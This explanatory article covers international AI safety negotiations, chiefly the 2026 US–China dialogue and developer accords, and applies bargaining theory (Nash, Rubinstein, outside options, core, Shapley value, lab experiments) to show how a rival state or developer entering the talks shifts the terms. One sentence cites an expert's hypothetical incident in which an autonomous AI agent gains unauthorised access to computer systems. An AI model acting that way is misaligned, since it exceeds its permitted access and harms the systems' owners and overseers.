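# Third-party entry into international AI safety negotiations and its effect on bargaining

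## AI safety talks and the ways a third party enters them

International AI safety negotiations are talks in which states, or companies that develop AI, try to agree on common rules for reducing the dangers of advanced AI systems. Such rules might cover testing before release, warnings after an accident, or limits on what anyone may build. The talks usually start with two parties or a small group, called the original parties. A rival state or company with its own AI programme becomes an entrant if it asks to join the talks, offers one of the negotiators a different deal, or keeps building while the others talk. An entrant can change what the original parties demand of each other and whether they reach an agreement.

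### The US–China dialogue

The most prominent talks of late 2026 are those between the United States and China. The two governments had met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, to little effect. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the mismatch between the American delegation of technical experts and the Chinese delegation of political and foreign-policy officials, and say the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Interest revived in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing the following month and agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American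 side, said at the time that the aim was to keep such models from non-state actors.

China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted by Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the outcome, which the White House published on 25 September. The two governments agreed to a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The White House said that both sides had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, which the Trump administration prefers for AI in general. Xinhua, the Chinese state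 news agency, reported the same dialogue and channel in *Urgent* (2026) but called the subject artificial intelligence.

Neither government explained which incidents would count or what notice they would owe each other. Experts suggested some examples to VOA, the American state broadcaster. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an autonomous AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their own companies to report such events, because they could not pass on warnings they had not received. On 10 November Bessent set out plans for the next stage, including an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He did not say whether the incident channel was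 working yet, as VOA noted in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. The Straits Times reported this in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, along with his remark that the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. No written statement from the summit contained the military pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry said more vaguely that the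 two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. It named no limits on military systems, as the Czech outlet Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

It remains unconfirmed whether the November round of the dialogue took place as scheduled. The Taiwanese outlet udn, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. Three days before that date, a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能對話，下一步該談什麼* (2026), treated the round as upcoming and proposed that the negotiators next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

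Nothing in the September agreement or the accounts of Shenzhen limits AI development. Neither government has promised to train smaller models, build fewer data centres or delay a release. Chris McGuire, a former American official, wants the talks to produce some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks too much. They would keep the dialogue to an exchange of technical practice, without trading concessions, and leave red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. McGuire himself said, at a panel VOA reported on, that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

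### What the developers have agreed

Developers have made their own arrangements, also without limits on development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposed outside evaluators who would work inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation among governments. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that month that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but he did not commit to any particular speed. Later in September six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Officials met the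 companies on 3 December to set dates, which CNA listed in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each board "will aim" to review compliance by the same January date. *EUA*, an article in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, reports that the signers will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

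### What two parties bargain over

Bargaining theory offers a simple way to describe what is at stake between two negotiators, A and B, before a third party enters. They can make a deal worth 10 in total, measured in whatever they value, such as a lower chance of a catastrophic accident or less money spent on a race. A party's fallback is what it receives if it reaches no agreement with anyone, which here is 0 for both A and B. The fallback is only the point from which they measure improvement, and the situation at that point may be quite dangerous.

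The gain from agreement is the total value of the deal minus the sum of the two fallbacks. For A and B it is 10 − (0 + 0) = 10. The equal split gives each party its fallback plus half of the gain:

share of A = fallback of A + ½ × (value of deal − fallback of A − fallback of B)

A and B therefore receive 5 each. If A's fallback were 2 instead of 0, the gain would fall to 8, and A would receive 2 + 4 = 6 while B received 4. A would get more because it would have less to lose from walking away, although the deal would still be worth 10 in total.

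The equal split is a bargaining assumption that suits two parties with similar patience, information and tolerance for risk. A negotiator who can wait longer will often get more than half of the gain. The rule also assumes that the parties can transfer any amount of value between them. Safety terms do not divide as neatly as money, but states can make up the difference with concessions elsewhere. The AI dialogue grew out of trade consultations that already covered tariffs and farm purchases, so the means for such side payments exist. MacCarthy and Schonander argue against using them. For example, they reject a trade in which China would get better chips in return for restricting its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

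These quantities help explain why Washington and Beijing have agreed on so little. McGuire observed that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each government may therefore think it would do well without a deal. If A and B are dividing 10 and each believes its own fallback is 6, they will fail to agree because neither will accept less than 6. This is true even if both are wrong and their true fallbacks are 0. Applying this arithmetic to the two governments is an inference, since nobody has measured their fallbacks and each has reasons to exaggerate its own.

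A pledge that both sides would have kept anyway adds little to either side's fallback. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander read that declaration as two governments stating a policy that each held for its own reasons and negotiating only the timing and setting of the announcement. On that reading, the declaration's benefit was reassurance, because neither government changed what it was going to do. The Shenzhen understanding covers a wider range of military operations, but it may also state policies that each side already held.

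### Why the deal must be worth keeping

A court can make a company pay for breaking a contract, but states have no equivalent for a broken AI agreement. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only when they consent to its jurisdiction, and it has no police force to enforce its rulings against a great power. A deal between A and B therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that whenever either party could break the deal, it must do better by keeping it.

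An equal split does not guarantee that both sides will keep a deal. Suppose a deal is worth 10 and gives A and B 5 each, but A could get 7 by secretly developing a system it had promised to stop, before B found out. B can foresee this and will refuse to sign, even though both would be better off with a deal that was kept. There are two common remedies. One is inspection. If B would discover the breach early, A might get only 3 from it and would keep its word. The other is a deal that yields 10 every year and that B would end for good on discovering a breach. A then has to weigh a single gain of 7 against 5 this year and 5 in each later year. Keeping the deal brings A 10 over just two years, so A will keep it if it cares enough about next year and expects B to still be there.

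Both remedies depend on the parties being able to recognise a breach, which they cannot yet do for the Shenzhen understanding. The American administration has not explained how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or a person must confirm each strike. Neither government has published rules or a method of checking compliance. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, similarly complained that neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice. These gaps may matter little while each government wants human control for its own reasons. A limit on development would be harder to keep, because a party that cheated could gain an advantage over one that complied. Some developers already make safety commitments that depend on what their rivals do.

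### How a third party enters

A rival, C, may appear while A and B are negotiating. C may be a state or a developer, and it can join the talks, make an outside offer, or develop AI outside the talks. The effects of each on the bargain are partly inferred, because most formal models of AI agreements have only two players.

**Taking a seat** means that C joins the negotiation, either at its own request or because one of the original parties brings it in. Russia did something like this in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met with Vladimir Putin on the same day as their own meeting. Trump and Putin had conceived the three-way meeting, the Los Angeles Times reported in *'Making history': Trump, Putin and Xi meet in unprecedented China summit* (2026). The expected subjects were arms control and the wars in Iran and Ukraine, not AI safety, and it was not clear that the three had agreed on anything of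 substance. A developer would take a seat if it asked to become the seventh signer of the White House accord. C's entry changes the deal that the parties have to divide. C may add to the deal's value by accepting limits on its own programme, but it will also want a share and may be able to withhold its consent.

**An outside offer** is an agreement that C proposes to one of the original parties, in place of the deal under negotiation or beside it. It can strengthen the party that receives it even if that party never accepts. China has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and participants at a meeting of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, floated a coalition led by the United States to shape AI rules. A government in talks over one of these proposals could treat the other as an outside offer, and competing offers to the European Union would work the same way. The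 most obvious thing a developer could offer is access to its models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing helps about 150 organisations in 15 countries to defend their systems against the kind of attack that Mythos makes possible. A developer would be making an outside offer if it promised a government such help on condition that the government drop a safety agreement with someone else. This condition is hypothetical, and Glasswing is a security programme.

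**Developing outside the talks** requires no seat and no offer. C is an outsider if it keeps building and the agreement between A and B does not bind it. China has been an outsider to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that share research and testing methods, since November 2024, because it was not a founding member. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are outsiders to the White House accord, whose six signers are all American. An outsider can change the bargain between A and B without speaking to either of them. If C keeps building the systems that A and B have agreed to hold back, their restraint may provide less safety than they expected, and their deal may no longer be worth 10.

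A single rival can do all of these in turn. It might develop AI outside the talks for a year, use its progress to try to win over one of the original parties, and eventually join the talks.

A mediator who brings no offer of its own is not an entrant, because it gives neither party a new partner to turn to. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, as its foreign ministry spokesman said in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A UN official could host the talks, carry messages and suggest wording, which might help A and B to agree, but the UN has no frontier AI programme to restrain. The criminals and terrorists whom Bessent hopes to keep away from powerful models are not entrants either, because nobody is proposing to negotiate with them, though they add to what A and B can gain by cooperating.

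## How an outside offer changes a two-party bargain

Suppose that C makes an outside offer to B, but not to A, while A and B are still negotiating. Bargaining theory predicts that A often need not give up part of its share to keep B in the talks. If B would have to leave the talks to accept, an offer worth less than B already expects from A should not change the terms. The same offer can improve B's terms considerably if B receives its benefits while the talks continue.

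### The Nash and Rubinstein solutions

The equal split of the running example is a simple case of a more general rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash imagined two fully rational negotiators with equal bargaining skill. He began with conditions that any reasonable settlement should meet. For example, the parties should not waste value that they could share, and parties in identical positions should receive the same amount. He then proved that only one rule meets all of his conditions. It selects the settlement that makes this product as large as possible:

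(A's payoff − A's disagreement payoff) × (B's payoff − B's disagreement payoff)

A disagreement payoff is what a party receives until the two agree. Before C appears, it equals the fallback, which is 0 for both A and B. A 5–5 split therefore gives a product of 25, a 6–4 split gives 24, and a 9–1 split gives 9. When the parties can transfer value freely, the rule reduces to the equal split, with disagreement payoffs in place of fallbacks.

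Nash left out the process by which negotiators reach their settlement. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled one in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). A proposes a division and B either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counter-offer. They can go on like this for as long as they want, but delay costs them something. Say that after each rejection the deal keeps only a fraction δ of its value. A then has to offer B just as much as B could get by refusing and making the next proposal itself. As the next proposer, B would keep the same share x that A keeps now, but of a smaller total. This means that 1 − x = δx, which gives the first proposer a share of

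x = 1 / (1 + δ)

If each rejection destroys a tenth of the value, δ is 0.9 and A keeps about 5.26 of the 10. B accepts the other 4.74 at once, because waiting would bring it no more. A gets slightly more because it moves first. As the time between offers shrinks, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches Nash's 5 and 5. Patience matters more than the order of moves. If B loses value from delay at twice A's rate, and offers follow each other quickly, A gets two thirds of the total.

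### Quitting for an offer and collecting it during the talks

Applying Nash's rule after C has made an offer requires deciding whether that offer belongs in B's disagreement payoff. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that the answer depends on why the negotiators settle. If they settle because they are impatient, the disagreement payoff is what they receive while the talks continue without agreement. If they settle because they fear the talks will break down, it is what they would have after a breakdown. In both cases, the disagreement payoff excludes an offer that B could take only by choosing to walk out.

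Economists call an offer of that sort an outside option. Suppose C offers B 3, and B must quit the talks to accept. B can threaten to leave, but A has no reason to believe the threat, because B would give up 5 to get 3. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) states that an outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than its holder would get from the bargain anyway. If one party's option is worth more, that party receives exactly the value of its option and the other takes the rest. If both parties have options worth more than their shares, they will not agree.

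A benefit that B receives during the talks is an inside option. It works differently from an outside option because B loses less by waiting. While the talks continue, A gets nothing and B gets something from C, so A has to offer B more before B will give up that benefit and sign.

### What offers of 3 and 6 do to the split

In the running example, C's offer of 3 leaves the split at 5 and 5 if B must quit to take it. If B can enjoy the 3 while it is still negotiating, its disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 3 and the gain left to divide falls to 7. B then gets 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 and A gets 3.5. (The figure of 3 is what the benefit would be worth to B if the talks never ended, so that one can compare it with a lasting deal worth 10.)

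An offer of 6 is more than B's original share, so B would now leave to take it. If B must quit the talks to accept, A can keep B by raising B's share to 6, which leaves 4 for A. A does not have to give B half of that 4 as well, because B has no better alternative. If B can collect the 6 while the talks continue, only 4 remains to divide, so B gets 6 + 2 = 8 and A gets 2.

| C's offer to B | B must quit to accept it | B collects it during the talks |
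|---|---|---|
| None | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 |
| 3 | A 5, B 5 | A 3.5, B 6.5 |
| 6 | A 4, B 6 | A 2, B 8 |
| 9 | A 1, B 9 | A 0.5, B 9.5 |
| 12 | No deal between A and B | No deal between A and B |

If C offers B more than 10, A cannot keep B, because A and B's whole deal is worth less than C's offer. This limit assumes that A would receive 0 after B left. If B's departure would instead leave A at −4, for example because B and C would then compete with A more effectively, A would be willing to offer B up to 14, but would have to find the extra 4 outside the deal.

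The figures for an inside option also assume that the benefit ends when B signs with A. B can ask A for more because signing would mean giving up that benefit. If the benefit continued after signing, B would collect 3 from C either way, and A and B would divide their 10 equally.

Talks can also collapse for reasons neither negotiator intended, such as a trade dispute. If C's offer of 3 would still be open to B after a collapse, it can raise B's share even though B would never leave the talks to take it. In their 1989 survey of bargaining models, Binmore and colleagues calculate a party's disagreement payoff in this case by multiplying what it would have after a collapse by λ / (λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which the talks risk collapsing and ρ is the rate at which the party loses value from delay. If λ is much larger than ρ, B's disagreement payoff is almost 3 and it gets close to 6.5.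 If the two rates are equal for both parties, B's disagreement payoff is 1.5 and it gets 1.5 + 4.25 = 5.75. An offer that B can accept only by leaving the talks may therefore matter more when the talks are fragile.

### How people bargain in experiments

Economists long ignored these differences and entered every outside option into Nash's formula as a disagreement payoff. This would give B 6.5 from an offer of 3 even if it had to quit the talks to accept. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared this prediction with that of strategic analysis, in which the option makes no difference unless the bargainer would actually leave. Their subjects bargained over a sum that lost value with delay. The experimenters randomly assigned outside options, which subjects could take only when responding to an offer. The strategic prediction performed well compared with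 the conventional one.

Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, later repeated the test with larger differences between the options. They ran it at a business school in Oslo in 2021 and 2022, and 136 students took part in the half of the study on outside options. Each pair had 80 units of experimental money to divide, and this sum lost a tenth of its value after every rejected offer. Each student also had an outside option that was worth either 20 or 60 at the start and shrank at the same rate. Some students received their options at random, and others earned them by their score in a ten-minute coding task. A student who received an offer could accept it, reject it and make a counter-offer, or take the outside option, which ended the match and left the other student with nothing.

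When both students had options of 20, responders received an average of 47.9 per cent of the money with random options and 46.9 per cent with earned ones. Rubinstein's formula predicts 47.4 per cent, the same as if there were no options. When the responder had an option of 60 and the proposer had one of 20, the responder's share rose to about 70 per cent, slightly below the 75 per cent that the option was worth. Brekke and colleagues regard this as a replication of the 1989 result. It is weaker evidence for the strategic prediction than it looks, because the conventional approach predicts nearly the same splits for these pairs. Under that approach, equal options favour neither side, and options of 60 and 20 already add up to the full 80, leaving no further gain to divide.

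Two other results from Oslo fit the theory less well. A responder with an option of 20 who faced a proposer with 60 should have received only about a quarter of the money. Such responders averaged 51.5 per cent with random options and 41.6 per cent with earned ones, so a strong option helped the student who made the first offer much less than the theory predicts. Responders also took the outside option in 25.9 per cent of matches when options were random and in 40.6 per cent when students had earned them. The theory predicts agreement in every match, because the proposer should always offer enough to prevent an exit. When a student left with 20 in the first round, the other 60 was lost. Brekke and colleagues speculate that students may have felt entitled to use an option they had worked for.

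Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, had already found larger departures from theory. They varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that bargaining would end and who moved first. Their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes were often wasteful. Players without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and players with one seemed to expect this. Even so, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, note that people in such experiments repeatedly make less use of a strong position than theory predicts, and connect this with the norm of splitting things equally.

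The order of moves also matters. In the models behind the outside option principle, a party can leave only after it has heard an offer, so its opponent always has a last chance to keep it. In theory, the first proposer has much more power if it can also leave as soon as the other side rejects its proposal. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) tested and confirmed this prediction, after allowing for a significant fraction of subjects who disliked unequal outcomes. In the running example, B might therefore use C's offer of 3 to get more than 5 from A, if B could make A a final demand and sign with C as soon as A refused.

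Taken at face value, the experiments suggest that an inside option of 3 would bring B less than the full 6.5, and that B may sometimes leave for an offer it ought to refuse. Governments and large companies bargain with expert advice and over much higher stakes than students do, so they may behave more as the theory predicts, but nobody has tested this in AI negotiations.

### Continued development and cooperation with C

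Economists developed these models for buyers and sellers or for firms and workers, so applying them to AI talks is an inference. The most important inside option in such talks is probably continued development. While the United States and China negotiate, each still benefits from whatever its developers can build. A limit on development would require each to give up some of that benefit. The party with more to give up could ask for better terms, even if abandoning the talks would be irrational.

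Suppose that continued development is worth 2 to B during the talks and nothing to A. The gain from agreement is then 8, and B gets 6 while A gets 4. Now suppose that B's progress also makes A less secure, a loss of 2 to A during the talks. The disagreement payoffs are then −2 for A and 2 for B, so the gain is 10 again, and A gets −2 + 5 = 3 while B gets 7. B gets more because the situation without an agreement is more dangerous for A, which may seem perverse in a safety negotiation.

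C can also provide an inside option. It might supply B with advanced chips or give B access to its models while B negotiates with A. Whether this strengthens B's bargaining position depends on what the deal with A would prohibit. If the deal required B to give up cooperation worth 3, A would receive 3.5. If the cooperation could continue without reducing the deal's value, A would receive 5. A clause excluding C therefore reduces A's share by 1.5, and is worth including only if it protects A from a loss at least that large. If C instead offered the chips only on condition that B leave the talks, B would have an outside option, and an offer worth 3 should have no effect.

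The parties can also change their disagreement payoffs while they negotiate. A developer can hire more researchers or start a larger training run, and a government can tighten its export controls. *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model* covers bargaining in which the payoffs during each period without agreement depend on both parties' actions. When the parties are patient enough, the model can have several outcomes, some of them wasteful. Agreement may come late even though both parties are rational and fully informed, but in some versions they still settle immediately. If A and B both keep developing AI during their talks, it may therefore be impossible to predict a single split from their starting positions.

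This also gives each party a reason to speed up during the talks. In 1953, Nash analyzed a related case in which each negotiator first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and the two then bargain. Each chooses its threat for its effect on the final split. Binmore and colleagues point out in their survey that the analysis works only if the threats are binding. A laboratory could announce that it will train a dangerous system unless its rival signs, but the threat might not be credible if the training would harm the laboratory too. Building the system would be more credible, but it may leave everyone less safe in the meantime.

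### When value does not transfer or offers are uncertain

All of these calculations assume that A can raise B's share by any amount, which safety terms may not allow. Suppose A and B can draft only two workable agreements, one worth 5 to each of them and another worth 7 to A and 3 to B. If C offers B 6, B will leave, although A and B could have produced 10 together. To prevent this, A would need to compensate B in some other way. The United States and China could do so with trade concessions. Two developers have fewer ways to compensate each other, and competition law might restrict what they can offer.

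A must also know what C has offered, but B has an incentive to claim an offer of 6 when it has only 3, or none at all. If B must quit to take the offer, A can concede 6 and be sure of 4, giving up 1 unnecessarily if B is bluffing. A can also hold out at 5, which leaves it with 5 if B is bluffing and 0 if the offer is real. When p is the chance that the offer is real, holding out is worth 5 × (1 − p) to A on average, which is less than 4 once p exceeds one in five. Even a doubtful claim may therefore win B a concession. Offers of computing power or model access may be particularly hard to judge, because A would have to know how much they are worth to B.

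Uncertainty can also make a real outside option hurt its holder. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who does not know how much a buyer values the good. A buyer who values it little can normally show this by taking a long time to respond. If the seller can break off and sell to someone else, delay becomes a less useful signal. Buyers who value the good highly then no longer always accept the seller's price immediately, and the seller can end up worse off than it would be without the alternative. In AI talks, B might similarly find it harder to learn how badly A wants an agreement once both know that B could leave for C.

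Finally, B must expect C to keep its word. C's promise may be no easier to enforce than A's, and if C breaks it after B has left the talks, B may get nothing from either of them. An offer of 6 is then worth 6 multiplied by the chance that C will deliver, so B should leave a deal worth 5 only if that chance is greater than five in six. If the chance is one in two, the offer is worth 3 and A can ignore it. B needs less trust if C is already supplying chips or model access, because B can see whether they arrive. B should still consider how long the supply will last, since C may have less reason to continue it once the talks with A have failed.

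## Bargaining among three parties

An outside offer helps B when C makes it to B alone. If C can also approach A, then A has another possible partner, and B may end up with less than it had before C appeared. Cooperative game theory studies which groups reach agreements in such situations and how they share the proceeds. Its models start from what each possible group could achieve by itself and do not specify who speaks first or how long the talks last.

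### Coalitions and their values

A coalition is a group of parties that make an agreement among themselves. Its value, written v, is the total its members can obtain without anyone else. In the running example, A and B can still make a deal worth 10. Suppose A and C could make one worth 8, B and C could make one worth 6, and all three together could make one worth 12. A party that signs nothing gets 0.

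v(AB) = 10, v(AC) = 8, v(BC) = 6, v(ABC) = 12

The three-party deal is the most valuable, because C's participation adds 2 to what A and B can produce as a pair. But A and B do better without C if their shares of the larger total are smaller than what they could get as a pair. Textbooks often assume that everyone will cooperate in such a case because there is more to share, an assumption that Shinoda and Funaki (2025) question in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*.

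### The core

The core is the set of divisions of value from which no coalition can break away and give all its members more. If x is the amount each party receives, a division belongs to the core when the shares add up to the full value and every coalition S receives at least what it could make alone:

x(A) + x(B) + x(C) = v(ABC), and the shares of the members of S add up to at least v(S)

In the example this gives four conditions:

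- x(A) + x(B) ≥ 10
- x(A) + x(C) ≥ 8
- x(B) + x(C) ≥ 6
- x(A) + x(B) + x(C) = 12

If A and B must have at least 10 of the 12, C can have at most 2. Similarly, B can have at most 4 and A at most 6. These limits add up to 12, so each party must receive its limit. The only division in the core is 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C.

An equal split of 4 each would fail because A and B could leave C out and take 5 each. If A gets 6, B gets 4 and C gets 2, no pair can gain by leaving out the third party, although the parties may still need inspections to deter cheating.

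Before C entered, A and B had 5 each. C now receives 2, exactly what its participation adds, so A and B still have 10 between them, but A now has 6 and B has 4.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way to divide the proceeds in 1953. The Shapley value gives each party the average of what it adds to the group, taken over every order in which the parties could join:

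share of i = (1 / n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(P and i) − v(P)]

Here n is the number of parties and P is the set of parties that joined before party i. Three parties can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
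| **Average** | **5** | **4** | **3** |

The Shapley value is therefore 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, list four conditions and note that only the Shapley value meets all four. It distributes the whole value, treats interchangeable parties alike, and gives nothing to a party that never adds anything. Fourth, if the parties play two games at once, each receives the sum of its shares in the two.

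None of these conditions guarantees stability. If A, B and C get 5, 4 and 3, A and B have 9 between them but could make 10 by leaving C out. The Shapley value is therefore better for measuring how much each party contributes than for predicting a deal that will hold, although Lu and Stancsics note that some models of alternating offers do lead to it. In this example, B gets 4 under both the Shapley value and the core.

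### Why B loses when C can also court A

Suppose C can deal with B but not with A. A deal between B and C is worth 6, so C could offer B at most 6. If B must quit the talks to accept an offer of 6, the offer leaves B with 6 and A with 4, as in the two-party case.

If C also approaches A, which is getting only 4, C can offer it 5 of their 8 and keep 3. B then has to lower its demand to win A back. The bidding stops when A has 6. If C offered A more, it would keep less than 2, and it can get 2 from a deal with B that leaves B with 4. B's share is 5 without C, 6 when C approaches only B, and 4 when C approaches both.

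The same thing happens if all three can sign together in both cases. With v(AC) at 0 and everything else unchanged, the core gives B at least 4 and possibly the entire 12, and B's Shapley value is about 6.7. With v(AC) at 8, both measures give B 4. In the core, B can receive at most 12 − v(AC), so each increase in the value of a deal between A and C lowers B's maximum by the same amount. Once that deal is worth more than 7, B receives less than the 5 it had at the beginning.

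A third party's interest is therefore valuable to one original party only as long as the other cannot attract it too. A government that welcomes an offer from C to put pressure on A may give A a chance to partner with C as well. This is an inference from the model, since the theory does not deal specifically with AI talks.

### When no division is stable

The example with 12 only just works. Suppose the three-party deal is worth 11 instead, perhaps because inspecting a third programme costs more than expected, and the values of the pairs stay the same.

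Adding the three conditions for the pairs counts each party's share twice:

2 × [x(A) + x(B) + x(C)] ≥ 10 + 8 + 6 = 24

The shares would have to add up to at least 12, and only 11 is available. The core is empty, which means that some pair can break any division the three might propose. For three parties that each get 0 alone, and whose joint deal is worth at least as much as any pair's, the core exists only if

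v(ABC) ≥ ½ × [v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC)]

If the three propose 6 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, then A and C together get 7 but could make 8 without B. They might leave B out and take 6.5 and 1.5. B, now with nothing, can offer C 2 and keep 4. A, now left out, can offer B 4.5 and keep 5.5. C can then offer A 6 and keep 2. Both members of each new deal get more than they did under the previous one, so the parties can go on like this indefinitely.

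Real negotiators eventually stop bargaining, often because a deadline arrives or because switching partners would use up too much value. The nucleolus, a third way to divide value, helps to show how much switching would have to use up. Lu and Stancsics define it as the division that makes the worst-off coalition's position as good as possible, compared with what that coalition could get alone. With 11 units to divide, it gives A about 5.67, B 3.67 and C 1.67. Each pair then gets only two thirds of a unit less than it could from its own deal. If leaving the talks and drafting a new agreement would use up more than that, the three-party deal could survive despite the empty core.

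All of this assumes that A and B's deal is worth 10 whatever C does afterwards. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) instead lets a coalition's value depend on how the outsiders group themselves. Whether the core is empty can then depend on what a coalition believes about the outsiders, and the paper gives conditions on those beliefs under which an equal split is in the core. In the running example, A and B might expect C to race ahead if they left it out, which would cut the value of their own deal from 10 to 8. The three pair values would then be 8, 8 and 6, and a joint deal worth 11 would be just enough for the core not to be empty. The only division in the core would give A 5, B 3 and C 3. A and B's fear of what C might do outside would help keep all three in the deal, but C would also get a larger share than it did when the total was 12.

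### What makes a party strong

When the core contains a single division, as it does with a total of 12, a simple formula gives each party's share. For A it is

x(A) = ½ × [v(AB) + v(AC) − v(BC)] = ½ × (10 + 8 − 6) = 6

A gets more when it can make good deals with either of the others, and less when they can do well without it. B is almost as useful a partner, but A comes out ahead because A and C can make 8 without B, while B and C can make only 6 without A.

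A stronger position is a veto, which a party holds when nobody can achieve anything without its consent. B had a veto when C could deal only with B, and lost it once A and C could make a deal with each other. In the table, the three-party value stays at 12, but the pairs that can reach agreement change. Where the core gives ranges, the shares must still add up to 12.

| Which pairs can make a deal | Core | Shapley value |
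|---|---|---|
| All of them | A 6, B 4, C 2 | A 5, B 4, C 3 |
| A–B and B–C (B has a veto) | A 0–6, B 4–12, C 0–2 | A 3.7, B 6.7, C 1.7 |
| A–B and A–C (A has a veto) | A 6–12, B 0–4, C 0–2 | A 7, B 3, C 2 |
| None (each has a veto) | Any division | A 4, B 4, C 4 |

A party can get a veto from the rules of the talks as well as from what it owns. If A and B agreed that nothing could take effect without all three signatures, C's Shapley value would rise from 3 to 4, even though C would still add only 2 to what A and B could have achieved as a pair.

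### Which AI inputs could give a state this position

The theory does not identify which states would be strong in AI talks, so what follows is inference. The useful test of a state's strength is how much the other parties could achieve without it.

The most needed partners on this test are probably the states with the most advanced AI programmes. If a safety deal works by restraining dangerous development, a deal between two states with small programmes restrains very little. The United States and China would therefore be more valuable partners for a third state than another country with a smaller programme. Neither would necessarily hold a veto, since the other could still make some kind of deal with its allies.

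Control over chip production is the most likely source of a veto. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, and it needs licences from the Dutch government to export them. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. An agreement that tracked advanced chips, or kept them from states that refused to sign, might achieve little without these suppliers' cooperation.

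A supplier whose product is essential for building AI can veto a safety agreement only if the agreement relies on controlling that product. The United States and China, for example, do not need Dutch consent to promise each other that they will not train a certain kind of system. The supplier's veto also weakens if the other parties stockpile chips or develop their own chipmaking machines, and the veto gives them a reason to do so.

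Electricity and sites for data centres look less promising as a source of bargaining power. They are scarce in some places, but many states can supply them, so a developer that one state refuses can go to another. A state could be in a better position if it offered a trusted place for inspections and neither original party would accept inspectors from anywhere else.

### How often people leave one player out

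In laboratory experiments, groups of three often exclude one member even when this wastes money. In *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game*, Okada and Riedl (1999) let one player propose a coalition and a division of its earnings, which the other members could accept or reject. A pair earned between 6.7 and 30 per cent less than all three would have earned together, and the excluded player received nothing. A large majority of proposers still chose a pair. Exclusion left between one sixth and almost one third of participants with nothing, where one third was the maximum possible. Okada and Riedl's explanation is that selfish proposers expected others to reject unfair offers, and satisfying one partner costs less than satisfying two. In the 2005 published version, they report that proposers mostly chose a pair when pairs' values were relatively high.

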